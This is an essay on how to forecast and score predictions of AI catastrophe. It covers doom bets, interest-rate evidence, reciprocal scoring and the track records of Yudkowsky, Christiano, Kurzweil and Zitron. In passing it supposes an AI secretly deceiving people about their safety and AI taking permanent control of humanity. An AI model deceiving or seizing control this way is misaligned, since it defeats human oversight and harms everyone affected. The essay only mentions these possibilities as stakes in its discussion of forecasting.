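Caplan (2017) published the full terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. If any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", the world has not ended. Under the terms, Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world. Neither side can argue that everyone lives in a simulation, or that a hidden AI is deceiving people into thinking they are safe. If either man dies, his heirs take over his side of the bet.

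Without interest, the break-even probability is 50%, because Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and pays $200 with the probability that the world survives. With interest, he could invest the $100 for 13 years. If p is the probability of doom and r is the yearly interest rate after inflation, the bet breaks even when

200(1 − p) = 100(1 + r)¹³,

so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

| Interest above inflation | $100 grows by 2030 to | Break-even probability of doom |
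|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

The last row shows why Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%. If rates were higher, he could double his money without betting.

The table makes the bet look more informative than it is, because it counts money that nobody would be alive to spend. Yudkowsky gains from being right only if he spends the $100 before the world ends, and he could do that with any loan. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in a comment on Caplan's post, asking whether he would have to pay back his own mortgage if the world ended. Someone who can borrow at 2% above inflation will owe $129 in 2030 for each $100, compared with $200 under the bet. That loan is cheaper if people survive and no worse if they don't, so even someone certain that the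 world will end has no financial reason to prefer the bet.

Taking Caplan's side of the bet doesn't require optimism either. A saver who thought doom 40% likely would still rather have $200 than $129 if they survive. The saver's main risk is that the pessimist forgets or refuses to pay.

Yudkowsky wrote beneath the post that he wanted to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" to keep the world going, and that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had won all of his. If people are alive in 2030, Caplan will have won $200 and kept his perfect record. Survival will also be two-to-one evidence for a forecaster who put the risk by 2030 at almost nothing over one who put it at 50%, but the bet did not commit Yudkowsky to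 50%. The result can't settle milder forecasts, because Caplan wins even if AI has killed most of humanity or taken permanent control of the rest.

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has taken the pessimist's side twice, at much worse rates. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026), who spells the name Colburn, reports paying him $250 in return for $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet by someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. This person gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn or his heirs will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation since April 2024, if any of them is alive at the end of 2027. Both bets would double the optimist's money in under four years, a return of roughly 20% a year. Interest matters little over so short a time, so the break-even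 probability is close to 50%. Colbourn could almost certainly borrow at a lower rate, which suggests that he wanted to make a public point and support a cause. The bets are some evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right.

Bets work better on outcomes that both sides can live to see. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made on X in August 2026 on whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and another bettor. MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 20% (60 divided by 300). Even this figure applies only to futures in which people survive. It is also a little too low, because $240,000 would be worth less to the winners in a booming economy.

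### What interest rates could reveal

In his 2026 post, Caplan writes that he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the person thinks extinction is. Someone who gives it a 10% chance over ten years thinks there is about a 1% chance each year that they will never have to repay a loan. This is like getting one percentage point off the interest rate, which is a reason to borrow a little more, but not to run up huge debts that they have a 90% chance of having to repay. Someone who gives extinction a 95% chance would find it much harder to justify saving for a pension.

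If enough people thought this way, interest rates would rise for everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expected doom would therefore be visible in real interest rates. People who expect to die soon see less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to make them rich also save less, because they will need the money less later. In the standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate is roughly

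r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly risk of death, g the growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer.

If every investor came to believe there was a 10% risk of extinction within ten years, δ and r would each rise by about one percentage point. If γ is 2, a common assumption, investors who expected consumption to grow one point faster would push r up by two points. High rates could therefore reflect either fear of extinction or expectations of faster growth, and a modest rise in expected growth would raise them more than a substantial risk of extinction would.

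Chow and his colleagues have a good reason to look at interest rates instead of comparing the prices of different investments, because extinction would make all investments worthless at once. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out at the same time depends only on what investors expect in cases where money still has value. A fear of extinction can therefore lower both prices without changing the ratio.

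In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating the chance of it. The second possibility is hard to rule out, because an investor who expects extinction has no easy way to profit from other people's mistake. A bet on rising rates pays off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings.

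The theory may also treat growth too simply. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI creates products that people badly want but can't buy yet, they might save more for them, and rates could fall.

Interest rates have in fact fallen on news of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi (updated July 2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the paper's simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme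 outcome (extinction or a world so rich that savings are pointless) by about 0.1 percentage points.

If the second reading were right, 30 releases would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of one extreme or the other by nearly three percentage points, so that estimate must have started at 3% or more. That seems unlikely. Andrews and Farboodi also mention explanations unrelated to doom, such as wealthy people saving their gains from AI in safe bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another, that AI makes American government debt safer by increasing tax revenue. It calculates that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt.

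The long-run real interest rate in the United States has nevertheless risen by about one percentage point since 2020, roughly the rise to expect if investors had adopted Hubinger's 10%. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI news caused the rise by adding up the changes in the three days around each major release. Over those days, each of their four estimates of the long-run rate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Interest rates therefore can't currently be used to measure how much doom investors expect, or whether they expect any.

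### Reciprocal scoring

Psychologists and economists have also tried to reward good long-run forecasts by scoring them against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which gives results within days, organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them at random into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The organisers then pay people based on the squared error between their prediction and that median, with smaller errors earning more. If the other team's median for extinction by 2100 is 2%, a prediction of 3% has a squared error of 0.0001 and a prediction of 10% has a squared error of 0.0064.

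People rewarded for agreeing may agree on a wrong answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. Zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three say zero, they win, and none can gain by changing their answer alone. The same is true of the other two numbers.

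The designers solve this by including someone who always does the work. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three will model the problem seriously, and that serious modelling leads to 500 million, then 500 million is the only answer that can win. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural one for forecasters to settle on if each expects the others to aim for accuracy. Large teams also discourage people from ignoring facts that they think the other side has missed. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

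Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The organisers offered some of them $100 prizes for being closest to the real outcomes, and others the same prizes for being closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group was entered in a random draw instead. In the table, lower scores are better, and one unit is the control group's standard deviation.

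| Group | Basis for the prizes | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | Real outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | Real outcomes | −0.87 |

Under reciprocal scoring, people who tried to match the superforecasters' answers were as accurate as people who tried to predict the truth, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to try. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, where lower is better).

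However, the experiment doesn't quite test the method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that it was closer to "proxy scoring", in which people try to match a separate, better-informed target. The superforecasters who served as the target earned their own prizes by predicting real events, which gave them a reason to be accurate. On extinction, the two teams would be scored only against each other.

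The second study used two teams that predicted each other's estimates. In August 2020, about two dozen people with excellent forecasting records spent two weeks estimating how many Americans COVID-19 would kill, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research also found that bans on large gatherings and federal contact tracing did relatively little, but it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

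Their forecasts of total deaths were too low. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. A forecaster who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have lost money under reciprocal scoring, because the other team expected far fewer.

The 2022 tournament used the method for its most distant questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the best fifth of superforecasters at this task gave a 0.4% probability of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

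*The Returns to Science* takes this as a sign that the people with low estimates understand the opposing arguments better. That may be right, and Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says that such scores identify good forecasters almost as well as real results do. But people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so in a group whose median is 1%, someone who believes 30% will tend to predict the group badly, whether or not 30% is the better estimate. Also, people who were better at predicting opinions tended to give lower estimates of risk, but people who were better at predicting the first 38 real outcomes did not.

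### Truth serums and markets that resolve themselves

The "Bayesian truth serum", which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Each person answers a question and estimates how others will answer. Suppose organisers ask 100 people whether they expect an AI catastrophe this century. Thirty say yes, but the group predicted on average that 20% would. Everyone who said yes scores the logarithm of 30/20, which is 0.41, and everyone who said no scores the logarithm of 70/80, which is −0.13. People also score higher if they accurately predict the share giving each answer.

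The method works because people treat their own view as a small piece of evidence about what others think. A person who expects a catastrophe will usually give a higher estimate of how many people agree than the rest of the group does, and so will expect an honest "yes" to be surprisingly common. According to Karger and colleagues, the method made answers to online surveys more honest in a later test. It can reward honesty without anyone knowing the truth, but the 30 honest people could all be mistaken.

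A self-resolving market pays traders according to its own last price instead of the outcome. Traders adjust a probability one after another until the market closes at a random moment. Someone who moves the probability from 5% to 10% makes money if it closes at 12% and loses money if it closes at 4%. Each trader should therefore give an honest estimate if they expect later traders to be honest and well informed. A simpler proposal is to ask people to predict what probability of extinction by 2100 will be given five years from now. Today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later estimates, so the answer should be close to an honest estimate today, apart from the small chance that nobody is left to ask.

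All these methods can go wrong if a group shares the same mistake. In the formal model behind reciprocal scoring, each person's private estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the errors cancel. If every careful forecaster makes the same wrong assumption about superintelligence, the errors don't cancel, and the person who doesn't make it gets the worst score.

Karger and colleagues, who designed the method, call it a "silver-standard" measure in their 2022 paper and say people should trust it only where it has been shown to work, for example by predicting events that anyone can check. They propose asking each long-run question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's forecast. People would get feedback on the second within days, and researchers could later compare the two. They also argue that having no score is worse, because nobody would then have a reason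 to make an effort. The control group in the 2021 experiment supports this argument.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort helps in this case. They argue that careful research can improve forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, but that there is little evidence to find about AI extinction. They add that the 2022 medians are now public, so future participants can start from them. A later tournament that produced figures close to 0.38% and 3% would then show mainly that people had read the earlier results.

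### Whether governments should use the numbers

This is part of a larger argument that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should happen, but no such theory covers AI. The third is to rely on a forecaster's track record, but a good record on elections is little evidence that someone can predict the effects of superintelligence.

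They conclude that the numbers are guesses, and that a government needs better reasons than guesses to restrict people's freedom. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, which would certainly burden some people to prevent a danger that might not arise. They don't object to forecasts of technical milestones or economic effects, which people can check.

A product manager at Metaculus replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones, because words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. The manager gave the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which also had no obvious set of similar events to count. While newspapers were publishing contradictory opinions, the probability of an invasion on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded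 on 24 February. This shows that forecasts of unusual events can be useful, but those forecasters had satellite pictures and reports of troop movements, and they learned the outcome within weeks.

The same reply gives an example of how numbers help people compare their views. One person puts the risk of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. A cyberattack that uses AI then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate. This supports the case for numbers, because nobody could have found the error if that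 person had only said "negligible".

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". The essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about a probability that nobody can calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the general objection in a note, saying that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone without permission could put the burden on the companies, and better forecasting can't settle which of them is right.

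Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk. The 2020 COVID-19 forecasters answered this kind of question when they estimated deaths with and without each measure. Suppose a law would halve the risk of extinction by AI, and a government thinks the law is worth passing if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The law would lower the risk by 0.19 points if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, and by 1.5 points if the experts' 3% is right, so it would be worth passing in either case. If the risk is 0.1%, the law would lower it by only 0.05 points and would not be worth passing. The government would therefore need to decide whether the risk is at least 0.2%, but not which group in the 2022 tournament was right.

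## What counts as a forecasting track record

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster's record on elections is little evidence of how well they can forecast superintelligence. Many people who argue about AI catastrophe don't have even that much of a record, though they or their admirers often say they have been right before.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, an essay by Jotto999 (2022) on the LessWrong forum, compares people who make such boasts to a financial pundit who keeps saying that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can know when, and takes credit every time the market falls. Because the pundit never counts a rising market as a miss, the falls are not evidence of forecasting skill.

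Jotto999 thinks that forecasters who want credit must make their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened, give probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and selection. A judge and a comparison with a baseline (a simple method that takes no skill) also matter in practice.

### The reason for each requirement

Forecasters need to write their forecasts down, with a date, because people misremember what they used to think. In 2021 Alexander Wei's doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 he announced that an OpenAI model he had worked on had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a much harder test. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025)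 reprints his announcement, in which he admits the error. He could say exactly how wrong he had been because he had written down a number. Metaculus stores each user's forecasts with their dates.

Without a probability, nobody can calculate a score or check calibration. "Likely" might mean 55% or 95%. If the event doesn't happen, the log score is 0.8 for a 55% forecast and 3.0 for a 95% forecast.

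Resolution criteria matter even for dramatic events such as the arrival of AGI. Metaculus' main question about AGI had written criteria, but they contained ambiguities that could have prevented a ruling, and a forecaster had to propose clarifications. Jotto999 has nonetheless heard several people say that nobody could dispute whether AGI had arrived.

People also need to agree on a judge before either side knows who will win. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet whose terms followed a Metaculus question, with one condition removed. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed at the start to decide the result if the two bettors could not.

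A record has to include every forecast. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts at 70% and 70 come true. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but an admirer could still publish an accurate list of 20 successes, and a critic could publish an equally accurate list of 20 failures.

The baseline shows whether the successes took any skill, which a correct forecast of police at an AI company, for example, did not.

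The number of forecasts matters because good forecasters have bad runs. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. With 100 events, the chance that half or fewer happen is almost zero.

### Grading the futurists

In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu (2022) applied several of these rules to people known for predicting technology. To avoid choosing famous failures, he took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to judge. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* reports that every one of them had a poor record.

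The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions and reported that 86% were right. Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%. Outside assessors also checked Kurzweil's forecasts for *Assessing Kurzweil*. They found slightly more than 10% of them impossible to decide, and the post concludes that he was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Grades can differ as much as Kurzweil's and Luu's only when the wording of the predictions leaves a great deal to the grader, which is a good reason not to let forecasters grade their own predictions.

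Even a correct hit rate is hard to interpret. *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that Kurzweil's predictions were not yes-or-no questions, so getting 30% of them right would be much better than chance. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder now called Coefficient Giving, looked at predictions science fiction writers had made 30 to 50 years ahead or more. Isaac Asimov got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky called the overall record fine but admitted he had no clear benchmark for "fine". Linch (2022), in *Dan Luu*, reports that Luu thinks the record is quite bad and that this weakens the case for today's efforts to predict the far future.

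A benchmark would need to show how surprising each prediction was when the futurist made it. Getting 7% of Kurzweil's predictions right would be impressive if well-informed people at the time would have given each a 1% chance, but very poor if they would have given each a 50% chance. Nobody collected those probabilities, so Luu and Karnofsky can agree on the hit rates and still disagree about how good the forecasters were.

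### Grading a sceptic

Luu later also graded the predictions of Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). A Reddit user had already posted a list of Zitron's failed predictions, but Luu suspected that the user might have picked the worst ones. He asked ChatGPT for a list that favoured neither correct nor incorrect predictions, read the posts it linked to, and corrected its readings of them. He also removed predictions that nobody could test or that had to be true.

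One of these was Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The prediction came true because OpenAI raised more money, but the Reddit user had counted it as a failure because OpenAI didn't collapse. Luu left it out because a company that doesn't cover its costs must either find money or close, so predicting that one of these will happen takes no skill.

Most of Zitron's testable predictions failed. In a talk in November 2024, he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $47 billion to $83 billion. Google's and Microsoft's revenue and profit also grew by at least 14% in each of 2024 and 2025. Zitron also said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini AI was so unrealistic that the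 company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million.

Zitron gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate exactly how badly he did. His log score is 4.6 if his remark about Gemini meant a 1% chance of success, and 1.2 if it was an exaggerated way of saying 30%. Luu takes the strong language at face value and concludes that Zitron is extremely overconfident. That seems fair, since readers presumably took the language at face value too.

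Luu's grading has weaknesses, since he was the only judge, he thinks little of Zitron's reasoning, and a chatbot chose the candidate predictions. In a stricter test, several graders would judge the predictions without knowing who made them. But Luu used company figures to judge the Meta and Gemini predictions wrong, so different graders would not change those results.

A friend of Luu's noticed many people commenting online that Zitron "isn't wrong, he's just early". Doomsday forecasters use the same defence when a date passes. In the online discussions Luu read, other defenders pointed out that people who exaggerate AI's progress have also been wrong. Luu had graded Kurzweil and the other futurists four years earlier, and as he says, their errors don't make Zitron's predictions any better.

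### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In spring 2022, Yudkowsky was telling readers that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI. Many took this seriously partly because he had worried about AI long before most people. In a May essay, Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky talked as if he had an excellent forecasting record when he had none in the strict sense.

The main example was a remark by Yudkowsky about the forecasting site Metaculus. Its forecasters had just moved their date for a weak form of AGI much earlier, after DeepMind presented Gato, a single AI system that could handle text and play games. Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent his life watching others change their minds in "excruciatingly predictable directions". Jotto999 replied that if Yudkowsky could predict how the forecast would change, he could have entered his own and had it scored.

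Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, partly defended Yudkowsky in the comments. He thought the forecasters should have changed their dates sooner, because Gato only combined parts that researchers had already published. He also objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". One of the Metaculus forecasters then explained that the question required a single system with a particular combination of skills. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build one, and when somebody did, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. The change was sensible given the question's wording, even if Gato showed little new about AI's abilities.

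Yudkowsky had explained that he didn't publish probabilities because he considered it harmful to name particular years and feared that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who never tests an intuition can't know whether it is good. The second point is hard to rebut. Yudkowsky may be right that his intuitions are better than his numbers, but other people can't check those intuitions, so they can't cite a track record as a reason to trust them.

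Yudkowsky also claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. People who replied to Jotto999 tried to settle who had won, with mixed results. One recalled that Hanson had expected AIs that used CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before AIs that could learn from ordinary human writing. Language models have shown that this was wrong. But the commenter warned that deciding afterwards whose view was "less surprised" by events is too subjective to count as a track record.

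Christiano thought that Yudkowsky had clearly won on how soon powerful AI would come and on whether general methods would beat specialised ones. But he thought Yudkowsky had done badly on another central point, because Yudkowsky had pictured a small team making a breakthrough in a basement and AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had only about 60 people when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, someone counted almost 300 contributors to GPT-4, and the commenter accepted this as evidence against his view. He had stated his expectation clearly enough for a single count to weaken it, but neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had stated theirs that clearly in 2008.

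### Garfinkel's list of failures

In June 2022, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people should not trust Yudkowsky's probability of doom more than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, a researcher who takes the risk from AI seriously, listed several predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident. The clearest was that deadly nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Another came from 2001, when Yudkowsky's institute planned to build an AI and expected it to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with nanotechnology might multiply economic output by 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

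Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later added that he had chosen the ones that came to mind after reading old documents about the history of the field, and that he should have told readers this at the start. Even with these disclosures, the list shows only that Yudkowsky has made some bad predictions, not how often he makes them.

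Defenders answered that he was about 20 at the time of the two clearest failures, and that his website disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. They also noted that the next sentence of the 2001 prediction called it "only a guess" that depended on funding. Missing that range of dates was ordinary bad luck if he gave it a 50% chance, but a serious error if he gave it 95%. He gave no probability, so nobody can tell which it was. When people change their minds, others have reason to expect better forecasts from them in future, but the old forecast stays on their record.

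A fairer complaint was that Jotto999 applied a double standard. Jotto999 had insisted that only scored forecasts make a track record, which ruled out Yudkowsky's successes, but then promoted Garfinkel's essay, which used unscored remarks to show Yudkowsky's failures. Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's list wasn't a track record either, but that critics may point out a forecaster's errors when the forecaster suggests they have been predicting well. That is reasonable, as long as admirers may point to unscored successes too. Anyone who counts Yudkowsky's early expectation of nanotechnology against him should also give him credit for his early warning that AI would matter.

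### When other people come round

The main point in favor of Yudkowsky's track record is that he warned about the danger from AI when almost nobody else took it seriously. Many leading researchers now share some of his concern, and his admirers count the early warning as a successful prediction.

Garfinkel replied with a hypothetical case in which someone in 2020 put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people would have raised their estimates, though they would have stayed far closer to 0% than to 50%. The forecaster could point out that other people's estimates had moved toward 50%, but this would not show that 50% had been a good estimate.

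For example, suppose that before the invasion the public put the chance of nuclear war at 1% and the early warner put it at 50%. If the invasion was three times as likely in a world heading for nuclear war as in one that was not, the public's estimate should rise to about 3% and the early warner's to 75%. The invasion is evidence that war is coming, but it widens the gap between the two estimates, and the rise in the public's estimate doesn't show which starting estimate was better.

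The other people could also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to whether Yudkowsky was right. He wrote a great deal and persuaded some of the people who now agree with him. Their agreement is evidence for his view only to the extent that they had independent reasons for it.

Another researcher objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people often have clean records because they never made a bold claim. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but a much weaker reason to adopt his probability. Garfinkel also distinguishes original thinkers from people whose numbers others should copy. The distinction matters because someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety and on preventing pandemics needs to know whether the risk from AI is 5% or 99%.

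### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky has one scored forecast about AI. In November 2021 he and Christiano looked for a question on which they disagreed, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to name a higher figure beforehand if he wanted more credit for being right. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%. No money was at stake.

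Yudkowsky and Christiano would count the result in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. A gold medal would be twice as probable under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's (16% against 8%), so Yudkowsky would gain one bit. If there was no gold medal, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his forecast made that outcome about 1.1 times as probable as Yudkowsky's did (92% against 84%).

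Yudkowsky and Christiano had not fixed every condition of their bet. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the olympiad it entered. Traders on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems in early 2025. Christiano ruled there that only the 2025 contest would now count, and he published detailed rules. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and would get no partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt.

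These rules already addressed an objection that the mathematician Terence Tao raised after the 2025 contest. Tao pointed out that results depend heavily on the conditions, and that a team could enter, fail and never mention it. Christiano had written his conditions before anyone knew the result, so he could not tighten them to avoid losing.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. The president of the IMO confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions, which the rules allowed if the grading was defensible. According to a comment on his post, Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

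Luck helped the systems win gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems they solved were unusually easy for the contest, and that only one other olympiad since 2000 had so few hard ones. The sixth was extremely hard, and neither system solved it. With the usual two hard problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have received the credit. He had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of one of these olympiads, and that did not happen.

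Yudkowsky won, but his forecast was not good either. Its Brier score was 0.71, where lower is better, against 0.85 for Christiano's. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. A commenter on Christiano's post who gave 30%, on what the commenter called "just an intuition", did better than both. Yudkowsky's forecast looks much stronger next to that of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave a similar event 2.3%, about a seventh of his probability.

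### How many such bets it would take

One bit is not much evidence. Christiano first wrote that a reader who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as him if Yudkowsky won the bet, but he moved this to a footnote after a commenter called it far too strong. Neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question.

Suppose the two disagreed in the same way on many independent questions, with Yudkowsky saying 16% and Christiano 8% each time, and suppose that 16% was the true rate. A hit multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 2, and a miss multiplies them by 84/92, or 0.913. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the average gain per question is

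0.16 × ln(2) + 0.84 × ln(0.913)

= 0.1109 − 0.0764

= 0.0345.

Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 2.996. Dividing this by 0.0345 gives 86.9, so it would take about 87 questions.

The calculation uses about 14 hits (16% of 87) and 73 misses. Each hit doubles the odds, so 14 hits multiply them by 16,384, and the 73 misses multiply them by about 0.0013. Together they give about 21 to 1.

That is only the typical result. Yudkowsky would get ten hits instead of 14 about one time in six or less often. The odds would then be roughly even, and the 87 questions would not show which of the two was better. If the true rate was 8%, it would take about 106 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in Christiano's favour.

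People could learn faster from questions on which they disagree more. If one person says 80% and the other 20%, and 80% is right, four questions are enough on average. But Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding even one clean disagreement that would resolve soon. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. None of these events could settle their disagreement quickly.

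The questions would also have to be independent, and 87 questions about AI and mathematics would not be, because one breakthrough could settle dozens of them at once.

Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's power, from 30% to about 50%. Both estimates are about how fast AI will advance, and the bet did not test whether an AI would harm anyone. He also wrote that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

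### "The AI people have been right a lot"

The newest argument from track records is about a whole community. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) describes attending a conference of the effective altruism movement in 2015, when he was a journalist. Alarmed by how much people there talked about AI, he wrote an article saying that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from helping the poor. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". Some of the people he met went on to shape the field, including Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end ordinary life within a year.

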